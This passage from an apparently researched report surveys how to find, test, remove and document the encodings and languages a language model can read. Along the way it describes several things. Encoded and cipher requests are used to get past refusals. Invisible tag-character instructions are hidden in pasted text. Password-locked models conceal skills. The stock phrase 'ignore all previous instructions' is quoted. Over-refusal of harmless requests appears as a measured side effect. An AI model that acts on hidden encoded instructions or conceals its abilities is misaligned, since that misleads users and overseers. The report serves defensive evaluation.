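None of these methods reveals the password. After fine-tuning, the model writes good programs for everybody, and nothing in those programs points to a sentence about a special problem. Guessing wouldn't help much either, since even 1,000 common words can form 10²⁴ eight-word strings.

Easy recovery helps testers find out what a model could do at its best, and it is relevant to whether training can remove a channel. It helps less with an inventory, because each entry has to state what the user types.

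In one variation, Greenblatt and colleagues used a language and a notation as the trigger instead of a sentence. They trained a model to do mathematics well when the problem was in English with formulas in LaTeX, the usual notation in scientific papers. The model did badly when the problem was in Spanish with formulas in a simpler notation called ASCII-Math. A few good examples in Spanish and ASCII-Math were enough to make it do well there too, but a tester who had used only that version would still not know that the model had been good at mathematics in English all along.

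Fine-tuning is more useful for checking a channel that is already on the list. Suppose a model seems unable to read Yoruba. The developer could fine-tune it on four Yoruba questions with good answers and then test it on new ones. Four examples are too few to teach a language, so a large improvement would suggest that the model already knew a good deal of Yoruba and needed only a little training to use it.

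The same result would be weaker evidence for a simple code, because four encoded sentences contain most of the alphabet and a capable model might learn a letter substitution from them. The developer could check this by repeating the experiment with a newly invented alphabet. If the model learned that one just as quickly, the first result would not be evidence that the model already knew the code.

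In either case, the developer must already know the language or code to write the examples. The improved scores also apply to the fine-tuned model, not the one the public uses, so an inventory should report them separately.

Many defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, search the training data for the planted examples. A developer could likewise search its own training data for text that appears beside an encoded copy of itself. This might turn up codes that nobody had considered, but it would miss any that the model understands by extending a pattern. Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models.

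### One model sets tasks for another

A different way to find unlisted abilities is to have a model think of the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that proposes tasks the scientist and the one that attempts them the subject. The two can be the same model. They work in a loop:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new pair, written as a short Python program with instructions and a scoring rule.
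2. It sees how the subject does on them and has up to five rounds to correct mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the proposal with the five most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject makes five attempts, and a success rate of at least 60% counts as a pass.
5. The tasks go into the archive as a capability or a failure, and the loop starts again.

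Each run went through 5,000 proposals. A program then grouped the surviving tasks into clusters by similarity.

| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task kept. Lu and colleagues paid people with experience of chatbots to check the results, and these checkers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's scores mostly matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of the answers passed by the judge that were correct with the share of correct answers that it passed, and a perfect judge would score 1. The automatic judge passed slightly too many answers, and it agreed with people less often on the hardest tasks.

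At the end of the first run, GPT-4o still accepted about 20% of new proposals as interestingly new, so the archive was far from complete, even as a list of what GPT-4o could propose.

### Codes among the tasks

GPT-4o was the subject in both runs, so the difference in task topics came from the model acting as scientist. When that was also GPT-4o, it occasionally set a cryptography problem, but none of the clusters was about ciphers or constructed languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tasks formed several such clusters. GPT-4o passed 87.0% of the 54 tasks in one on constructed languages, and 77.8% of the 27 tasks in another on ciphers with linguistic, historical or cultural themes.

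These results reveal little about what GPT-4o can read, because in the published examples it has to invent a code or write in one. In one example, GPT-4o was told to replace each letter with one of ten colour words and encode "THE QUICK BROWN FOX". It used animals instead, which Lu and colleagues list as a failure to follow instructions.

As an encoding, the reply is correct. All 16 letters match the key that GPT-4o gave, from "deer wolf lion" for "THE" to "tiger lion bird" for "FOX". But tasks come in pairs, and the paper may have printed the instructions for one task beside the reply to the other. Two examples that the paper lists as successes have a similar mismatch. A question about the invented language Lojban has a reply about Ithkuil, another invented language, and a question about a species called Resonants has a reply about Chromavores.

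The code would make a poor input channel anyway, because it has only ten words for 26 letters. "Dog" stands for A, K and U, so a reader would have to guess which letter is meant.

### What the scientist leaves out

The search is limited to tasks that the scientist model can come up with. The model writes its tasks in Python, so it could produce text in any of Erziev's encodings with one line of code, even if it could not read the result. But it would first have to come up with an idea such as adding 118,784 to every character's number.

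Running the same scientist again doesn't help much. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times with different random choices, for 500 proposals each, and got much the same spread of tasks. They present this as a strength because it gives each model a stable profile, but it also means the same topics are probably missing every time. They recommend using several different scientists. A current model would probably propose more codes than GPT-4o did, if only because its training data contains more about them. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) still uses this approach, with a very similar prompt for its own scientist.

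The novelty filter is also a poor fit for an inventory because it rewards variety. After one task with shifted Unicode characters, GPT-4o would probably discard a second task with a different shift as a repeat, but an inventory needs the success rate across the whole family of shifts. It makes sense for the scientist to suggest the family and for an ordinary program to test a random sample of its members.

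Somebody then has to decide which findings matter. Lu and colleagues asked people to mark the results that surprised them, and they marked about 37%, too many to be useful. A model used to predict people's surprise did no better, so the researchers chose their examples by hand. Choosing would be easier for input channels, because a developer can compare each finding with the documentation instead of judging whether it is surprising.

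### Features that respond to Base64

A third approach starts from the list of numbers, *x*, that a layer of the model produces at each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, *f*, in which nearly every number is zero. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it computes

*f* = σ(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc) and *x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

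where σ is a simple function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s so that *x̂*, the reconstruction, stays close to *x* while *f* stays mostly zero. Each position in *f* is a feature. If a feature is active only on Hebrew text, say, researchers label it a Hebrew feature.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a tiny one-layer language model and found features for several of the channels in this report. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Others responded to Hebrew, hexadecimal numbers and Base64.

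The researchers found one Base64 feature when they allowed 512 features in total, three when they allowed 4,096, and many more when they allowed 16,384. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and one mostly to digits. This split probably came from the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is a sign that the next character isn't a digit.

The third was harder to explain, until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is Base64 for six spaces. It responds to Base64 that encodes ordinary text, rather than pictures or other files. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, and a person listing formats, or a model proposing tasks, would probably have written only "Base64".

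### Could a feature list serve as a channel list?

A feature for a kind of text shows that a model recognizes it, but not that the model can read it, just as many people can recognize Armenian script without being able to read it. The one-layer model used its Base64 features to predict more Base64, but it was almost certainly too weak to decode a sentence. Probe results call for similar caution, because some probes seemed to detect harm in ciphers that the underlying model couldn't decode.

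Features for meaning would be better evidence of comprehension than features for format. If a model has a feature that responds to Kenya in English text, a developer could check whether it also activates at the end of the Base64 question about Kenya's capital, but not for a Base64 question about France. That would be good evidence that the model understood the question, even if it refused to answer. But this, too, only tests a code the developer has already chosen.

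Counting features wouldn't give the number of channels either. Base64 is one channel but could have dozens of features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably doesn't have a separate feature for each of the 1,299 Unicode encodings it understood with a hint. If it reads them by a shared method, a few features might cover them all, and a list of features wouldn't show where the method stops working.

Nobody knows when such a list is complete. *Features in an 8-layer Model* (Jermyn, Conerly and colleagues) extended the work to a larger network, but Anthropic still reported no clear evidence that it had found all of the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4 and concluded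 that autoencoders have to be very large to recover everything relevant. Spending one minute on each of those features would take a person 30 years without a break. Models can write the feature descriptions instead, as Claude did for Anthropic in 2023, but somebody still has to check them.

The sample text also limits what the autoencoder can reveal. The autoencoder learns from the activity that this text produces, and researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. In the 2023 study, 168 of the 4,096 features never became active on 100 million examples. If the sample contains no messages in Byzantine musical symbols, a feature for them will probably never form, or researchers will have no examples to label it by. The developer could add such messages, but would have to think of them first.

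Within these limits, features could supply good candidates. A developer could search the feature descriptions for anything that sounds like a format or a code, then send the model harmless messages in each one. *BehaviorBox* (2025) offers a way to compare model versions. It trains an autoencoder on descriptions of words in context together with the probabilities that different language models give those words, so its features can mark kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. On a sample rich in codes and garbled web pages, it might show which formats a new version predicts better than the old one. A model can predict a format better without understanding it, so these formats would also need testing.

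### What 300 failures show

Whichever method suggests a family of codes, the developer will often test a sample and find nothing. That result has a precise value. Suppose the developer draws 300 encodings at random from a family and the model fails on every one. If the model can read a share *p* of the family, the chance of 300 failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

For *p* = 1%, the chance of failing all 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the model could read more than about 1% of the family, it would fail all 300 less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound. Its exact value is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, and dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

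The bound limits the share of codes that are readable, so a large family could still contain many readable codes. The last column of this table uses the 134,550 letter substitutions that change exactly four letters of the alphabet.

| Tests, all failed | 95% upper bound on the readable share | Readable codes that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 12,800 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 1,300 |
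| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 130 |

In Erziev's sweep, GPT-4o mini understood 3 of the 4,342 Unicode encodings without a hint. A random sample of 300 would have missed all three 81% of the time. The developer could then have correctly reported that GPT-4o mini read less than 1% of the family, but would not have known whether it could read any. Without a success, the developer could have settled that question only by testing the whole family.

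The calculation also assumes that the model passes whenever it can read an encoding. But the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood only one in six of the encodings without a hint that it understood with one. If a test detects only one in six readable encodings, the model could fail 300 times and still be able to read about 6% of encodings. Better prompts, repeated attempts and fine-tuning could help tests detect more of the readable encodings, and this may be the most practical use of elicitation in an inventory.

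The bound holds only for the family that the developer sampled, and only if the sample was random. If all 300 encodings came from the empty planes of Unicode, the result would not apply to the occupied planes, Base64, Yoruba or the next version of the model. A family that nobody has thought of has not been tested, so its upper bound is 100%.

An inventory with many such entries needs larger samples. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 20 families the chance that at least one is too low could reach 64%. About 600 tests in each family would reduce that chance to 5% while keeping every bound at 1%.

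## Can training remove a channel?

If tests show that a model reads Base64, its developer might want to train it to be unable to read the code, to decline anything written in it, or to follow the same rules there as in plain English. People often confuse these three aims. The developer could tell which one the training had achieved by sending the model two Base64 messages, the question about Kenya's capital and a harmful request.

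| Aim | Reply to the harmless question | Reply to the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | A misreading, or "This text makes no sense" | A misreading, or "This text makes no sense" |
| Declining | "I only take questions in plain text" | "I only take questions in plain text" |
| Ordinary rules | "Nairobi" | A refusal |

The attack success rate is zero in all three rows, so only the response to the harmless question distinguishes them. Users would quickly notice the difference, because a model that can't decode the text and one that declines to would both fail to help a programmer who pastes in an encoded error message.

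### Keeping a language out of the model

The most direct way to stop a model from reading something is to leave it out of the pretraining text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried this with Spanish in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small models, the largest with 64 million weights, on simple stories in English and Spanish, and measured how well each model predicted Spanish text. Filtering worked when it caught every Spanish story, but the model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a small share.

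They also tested a method that tolerates such mistakes better. In each layer, it reserves for Spanish one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 units that process the heads' output.

1. Text labelled as Spanish adjusts only the reserved part.
2. Text labelled as English passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to manage without it.
3. Unlabelled text, which includes any Spanish the labels missed, adjusts everything.
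4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Spanish text that the labels miss still mostly adjusts the reserved part, because the model already handles Spanish there. When the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 0.7% of that amount, or 965,000 tokens. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on filtered data.

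A developer could also keep a copy of the model with the reserved part intact. Shilov and colleagues suggest this for knowledge that is both useful and dangerous. The same approach might suit a code that programmers need but the general public doesn't.

### Removed or only suppressed?

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers prefer to remove a skill from a finished one, which is called unlearning. Researchers usually check the result with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on the missing material and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the skill. If the first model learns much faster, unlearning had only suppressed the skill.

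Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's behaviour can be misleading about what training has removed. They trained one model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model's output made it appear to have lost its Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model.

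A third network started from random weights and copied the same English-only model, then learned Korean about as slowly as that model. The leftover Korean must therefore have been in the bilingual model's weights, where no test of its replies would have found it. Password-locked models had the same weakness, since one good example often restored their hidden skills.

Copying a model into a fresh network is called distillation, and it also worked after three standard unlearning methods. It costs a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the old network instead of starting a new one. If θ stands for the weights after unlearning and *N* for random noise, the damaged weights are

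(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then relearns its permitted skills by copying the undamaged one. Larger values of α made Korean harder to recover and took more computing. The strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered text, for 60% to 80% of the computing.

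The method more clearly weakened Gemma 2 2B, a model that people actually use. After the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from it, its score on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. They suspect they distilled the model on too little text.

Shilov and colleagues ran relearning tests on biology rather than Spanish, using a larger model trained on Wikipedia. After a standard unlearning method, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology to get back to its original level. Models that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, and the model with the reserved part needed 92 million.

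### Why a code is harder to remove than Korean

These experiments show that training can keep a language out of a small model. But both studies measured only how well a model predicted Spanish or Korean text, and neither tested it with questions in those languages. A model that predicts a language badly might still understand the main point of a message.

A developer can filter Base64 out of the training text, but filtering can't remove a model's ability to read codes that never appeared there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, could read some Unicode encodings that it had probably never seen in training. To remove that ability, a developer would have to remove the model's general skill of spotting substitutions, which it also needs for misspellings, puzzles and ordinary programming.

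A user can also restore the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to be vulnerable to prompts that supply the removed information. For example, a prompt can explain a random alphabet. A model with a code tool can use it to decode Base64 even if it can't do so on its own.

Narrowing the tokenizer would close some channels more reliably. If the vocabulary had no way to represent the Byzantine musical symbols, they would all reach the model as the same "unknown" marker. Like deleting invisible characters before they reach the model, this can't block Base64 or letter substitution, which use ordinary letters. Applied widely, it would also shut out people who write in rare scripts.

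### Training a model to decline

A company with a shopping assistant may not care whether the model can write poetry, as long as it doesn't do so for customers. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models to accept a few kinds of task and answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." They trained on up to 2,048 allowed requests and as many forbidden ones, then tested the models on kinds of forbidden request that had not appeared in training.

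They compared several methods:

- A system prompt, the developer's standing instruction, tells the model what to refuse.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example requests with the desired replies.
- Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains it to favour the desired reply over an undesired one.
- A probe reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to let the request through.
- Circuit Breakers changes that internal activity.

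Circuit Breakers compares the model's internal state before training, *h*, with its state afterwards, *h′*. It keeps ‖*h′* − *h*‖² small for allowed requests, so the state changes little, and pushes max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)) towards zero for forbidden ones, which turns the state at right angles to its old direction. The model's response to a forbidden request then often breaks down into one repeated token.

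The table gives refusal rates for Mistral 7B when the allowed tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarizing, and the forbidden examples were mathematics and program execution.

| Method | Allowed requests | Forbidden, kind seen in training | Forbidden, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% |
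| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The fine-tuned model refused almost everything it had been trained to refuse, but only 28% of the new kinds, fewer than with the system prompt alone. The probe handled new kinds best, but it also blocked nearly a fifth of the allowed requests. In other experiments, fine-tuning generalized much better when the forbidden examples were more varied.

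Base64 appeared to get past every method, but the replies were mostly stock phrases such as "Hello world!" or invalid Base64, so users got nothing useful. Mistral 7B also misread nearly all the Base64 in Maddula's tests. The restriction still failed, because a model limited to judging film reviews should decline a string it can't read, since such a string isn't a film review. With a model that reads Base64 well, the same failure might let complete requests through. Yunis and colleagues didn't test requests in other languages.

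The same methods could train a model to accept plain English and decline codes. Their results suggest that a few examples in Base64 and Morse would teach it to decline those two, with much weaker effects on codes it had not seen. The developer would also have to decide what counts as a code, because a support question may legitimately contain a line of Base64.

### Ordinary rules in more languages

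Turning people away because of their language is a poor solution, and most research instead tries to make models follow their usual rules whatever the language. MPO, a 2025 method, measures how much more a model favours a safe answer than an unsafe one and tries to make that gap similar across languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that MPO consistently beat older methods.

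Neuwinger and colleagues retested a public MPO model on 315 harmful requests, each in nine languages other than English. It answered 3.9% of them, compared with 3.3% for the Llama 3.1 8B model it was trained from. The difference is only about 17 answers out of 2,835, and the original model answered so few that there was little room for improvement, but the retest shows no sign of a benefit.

Their own approach was to produce far more training data. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers first replaced the harmful words with labelled blanks. They translated these templates and filled the blanks in each language, once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones. For example, a request for instructions to make [blank] at home is harmless when the blank is filled with "soap". The researchers turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

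One study fine-tuned several open models on refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general instructions, and then applied DPO. It tested the models on a separate set of requests in 59 languages besides English, 16 of which had not appeared in this training.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Left-out languages, before | Left-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
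| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

The models had learned something more general than a separate list of refusals for each of the 44 trained languages. Some of the left-out languages are closely related to trained ones, as Bosnian is to Croatian and Serbian. But the attack success rate on Apertus also fell below 2% in Basque, Georgian and Welsh, which have no close relatives among the trained languages.

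Two of the left-out languages were exceptions to these averages. Apertus still answered 6.9% of harmful requests in Hausa, down from 11.1%, and 9.7% in Zulu, down from 12.4%. Without these two, its average for the left-out languages would be 1.4%, close to the figure for the trained ones. In Yoruba and Amharic, which were in the training data, its rate fell from above 26% to below 1.5%. Training directly on languages with little text therefore worked, but transfer to such languages was less reliable. The review likewise cites research in which safety training mainly helped languages well represented in pretraining.

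### What the training cost

Olmo refused 10.3% of harmless requests in English before the training and 10.1% afterwards, so a test in English would have shown no side effect. A Swahili speaker would find the trained model safer but much less useful, as its refusals of harmless requests in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. In Estonian, they rose from 0.4% to 43.6%.

Apertus and Llama largely avoided this damage. Across languages other than English, Apertus's average refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, and Llama's rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. People who checked a sample agreed with 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. But mislabeling hardly explains why Olmo's refusals jumped in Swahili and stayed level in English.

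Comprehension also makes these figures harder to interpret. In Georgian, which was left out of the training data, Llama's attack success rate fell from 21.3% to 2.2% and its refusals of harmless requests fell from 3.1% to zero. A model that replied to everything with irrelevant text could get similar scores, because neither measure shows whether the harmless requests got good answers. In Amharic, Olmo's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was in the training data. Perhaps Olmo had learned enough Amharic to follow requests that it had previously misread.

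The models also got worse at mathematics. On a set of school problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5% and Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions in the training mix caused the drop, and one comparison supports this. When they fine-tuned five pretrained-only models on the safety data alone, mathematics scores stayed about level or rose in four of them.

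That version had another drawback, which would affect programmers. After fine-tuning on the safety data alone, Apertus refused 38.7% of 750 harmless requests about computer security, and Llama refused 27.5%. DPO then reduced both rates to below 4%.

Other attempts to extend a model's languages have weakened its safety. The review describes a study in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages had this effect even though the training text was harmless. In another study, researchers trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which raised attack success rates by up to 16.6 percentage points until they filtered out the ambiguous refusals.

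### Do the rules spread to new codes?

There is a good argument that training works as a series of patches. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare safety training to adding security to the internet after it was designed. A model can act on many more inputs than fine-tuning can cover, so they expect attackers to switch to another language or encoding whenever a developer fixes one. They note that a simple instruction to ignore all previous instructions worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months.

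This is mostly an argument by analogy. The film-review experiments support it, since narrow training spread poorly. The results for the left-out languages are evidence against its strongest form, because training on 44 languages was enough to protect most of the other 16.

The opposing expectation is that a model that reasons about a request will apply its rules whatever form the request takes. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an early example, in which a prompt told ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language. Its answers in other languages became safer and began to resemble its English refusals. Deliberative alignment builds a similar step into training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how the model learns to identify the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. A policy about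 weapons applies equally to a request in Morse if the model decodes the request before consulting the policy.

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as its first defence, a hidden scratchpad where the model must decode any cipher in the prompt before it replies. The model then refuses if the message is harmful or the cipher is too hard to decode. Refusing whatever it can't decode could be a nuisance, because programmers often paste in password hashes, encrypted files and other strings that nobody is supposed to decode.

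They did not build the scratchpad, and their evidence comes from o1, which reasons privately before it replies and often blocked conversations in cipher that its preview version had allowed. Longer conversations could still get past it, so they recommend running the check on every message. They don't report how often o1 also blocked harmless messages in cipher, which would show whether it was applying its rules or just avoiding codes.

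Their second defence would look for internal activity that many encodings have in common and use it to trigger a safety check. The evidence for this comes from one yes-or-no question, in one code, on Llama 3.1 405B. They tracked how strongly the model favoured each answer from layer to layer. The results show that the code disturbed the model's processing, but don't identify a signal shared across encodings. The earlier probes that worked on unfamiliar ciphers are more encouraging, but they monitor a model without changing how it behaves.

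Erziev's attacks are indirect evidence that safety training can carry over to codes it didn't include. Encoding a request was not enough by itself to get past the models' refusals, and probably nobody had trained them to refuse requests in Byzantine musical notation. But outsiders don't know which codes the companies used in safety training.

A proper test would resemble the one with 16 left-out languages. Researchers could train a model on harmful and harmless requests in Base64, Morse and a few hundred random alphabets, then test it on Atbash, ROT13 and new alphabets. They could also send harmless messages in each code before and after the training to see which of the three aims the training had achieved.

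Training data would be much easier to get for codes than for Zulu, since a short program can write any request in thousands of codes. But the training might also make the model better at reading codes, as it may have made Olmo better at reading Amharic, and the model might still not follow its rules in some of the codes it learned to read.

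## What developers write down about inputs, and whether the list belongs there

A developer who has measured how well a model reads Base64 or Yoruba has to decide where to record the result and who should see it. The EU's AI Act already requires some documentation of inputs. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must write two documents about each model.

One document is for national regulators and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. *Annex XI* lists what it must contain, including "the modality (e.g. text, image) and format of inputs and outputs". The other document is for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what that document must contain, including the same item and the maximum size of inputs and outputs.

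Neither annex explains what counts as a format. A lawyer could argue that the word includes Base64, or that it only means things like plain text and image files.

### The Commission's form

Many providers will rely on a ready-made form in the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission page, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency rules.

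The *Model Documentation Form* marks which readers each answer is for. These are the items closest to input channels.

| Item | What the provider enters | AI Office | National regulators | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of input | Ticks for text, images, audio, video or "other" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | One figure for each type | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | About 200 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
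| Preparation of the data, including tokenization | About 300 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope of the data, including its languages | About 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |

Providers give downstream companies their part without waiting for a request. The authorities have to ask, and must keep what they receive confidential.

A provider whose model reads Base64, Morse code and invisible tag characters could truthfully tick only "text" on the form, which has no field for encodings. The form mentions language only as a feature of the training and test data. That description doesn't go to downstream providers, so a company planning a Swahili advice line would not receive it through the form.

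*Annex XI* requires more for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. Their providers must describe their evaluations, the results and how they identify limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. A provider that had tested harmful requests in Base64 could report the results there, but the annex doesn't require providers to test any particular format, code or language.

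So the law doesn't directly cover formats that the provider never intended, but providers may still document them, because both annexes set only minimum requirements.

### Which text counts as an instruction

Companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts Anthropic, which trains its models against a "constitution" of principles, with OpenAI, which maintains a detailed specification called the Model Spec.

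In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) defines valid input as a conversation, which is a list of messages. Each message has a role, such as developer, user or tool, and content made up of text, "untrusted text" or other data such as images. This definition is close to a grammar for a message's structure, but it doesn't limit what the text inside may be.

Anthropic's page on languages documents how well a model understands its input, for example by giving its score for Swahili relative to English. The Model Spec mostly covers a later step, when the model has read some instructions and must decide which to follow. Instructions have authority if they appear in "unquoted plain text" in a message from OpenAI, the developer or the user. Instructions in quoted text, images, web pages and tool outputs have none by default, though a user can ask the model to follow them.

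Suppose a user types the Base64 question about Kenya's capital without quotation marks. The question is "plain text" in the programmer's sense of characters without formatting, but not "plaintext" in the cryptographer's sense of a message before it is encoded. The model should probably answer it either way. Under another part of the Spec, the model is meant to work out what a user wants even when the user gives no instructions, such as when someone pastes in an error message, and a person who sends an encoded question most likely wants the answer.

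The rule is clearer if the same Base64 line appears on a web page that the model is summarizing. Because the page has no authority, the model doesn't have to follow instructions on it, however they are encoded.

Invisible tag characters are harder to classify. An instruction hidden in an article that a user pastes in is unquoted text in the user's message, so it seems to have the user's authority. But in one of the Spec's examples, a pasted article ends with a visible request to search the user's email and forward the results, and the model should help with the article and ask whether the user wants the rest done. The model has more reason to ask when the request is written in tags, because the user can't have read it.

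The first Model Spec, from 2024, relied more on a list. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its rule that text is untrusted by default if it is in quotation marks or in YAML, JSON or XML, which are common formats for structured data. A rule based on where text comes from is easier to apply to a format missing from the list.

Developers can be unsure how to use even an intended format. In *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether labelling a block of text "untrusted_text" is the correct way to mark it as data. The label had seemed to work with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused to follow instructions inside the block. But that model is older than the Model Spec, so it probably inferred the meaning from the words "untrusted text" or from the developer's other instructions. The label may therefore be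 a format that the model understood without anyone having planned it.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Spec, on 18 August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A statement that a model reads Base64 but makes mistakes in long messages would fit well under that title.

### 200 reports about one model

Outsiders can tell a developer about channels it missed, but only if both sides agree on what counts as a problem. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed defining a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". Their definition of scope covers the range of valid inputs, so by their standard a developer who leaves inputs out has documented the scope only partly.

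Organizers tried out the idea on the Allen Institute for AI's model OLMo and the WildGuard filter in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. A report had to show that a problem was important, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted the model card, which describes the model's purpose and limits.

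The card was deliberately broad. OLMo was meant to support all common uses of language models, and WildGuard was meant to block harmful ones. This gave participants plenty to disprove but made some reports hard to judge. One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or made up. It was unclear whether this was a flaw, because the card could be read as promising legal advice, but according to another document, which participants had not received, the model wasn't meant for that. The panel added an explicit exclusion to the card.

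The same problem would arise with an encoding. If somebody had shown that OLMo answered questions written in Base64, the panel could not have told from a card covering "all common uses" whether this was a success or a flaw. It would be unexpected behaviour if the card covered only English prose, but if the card covered any text, failing to read Base64 would be a flaw.

The panel also had to separate occasional mistakes from systematic failures. It sent most reports back at the first stage, often because they gave only one example of a well-known weakness. During the first day, the organizers began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a general failure. So many people then submitted individual jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that the organizers stopped paying the $50 prize for them by the end of the day. One security engineer, frustrated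 at first, learned to build systematic cases and left with $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out.

Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use to its maker, while a reliable way of getting past the filter is worth reporting. For an input channel, the developer would need to publish how often the model normally misreads messages. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether ten misread messages are a flaw or ordinary performance.

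Some failures came from the system around the model. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the event's software sent the prompt to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore, instead of blocking the prompt. Participants didn't know this. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the whole system. This matters for input channels too, because a filter can delete tag characters before they reach a model that may be able to read them.

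They also distinguish two ways of writing a model card, and suggest combining them. A *denylist* allows every use except those known to be unsafe, as the panel did when it excluded legal advice. An *allowlist* states which uses are permitted and treats all others as outside the intended use. A developer combining the two for inputs might allow text in 30 tested languages, exclude invisible instructions, and say that it has not tested anything else.

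### Reporting a flaw that many models share

Johann Rehberger had to report the problem with tag characters to each model company separately. In *FLARE-AI* (June 2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that this is typical. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories, and developers rarely shared the reports with one another.

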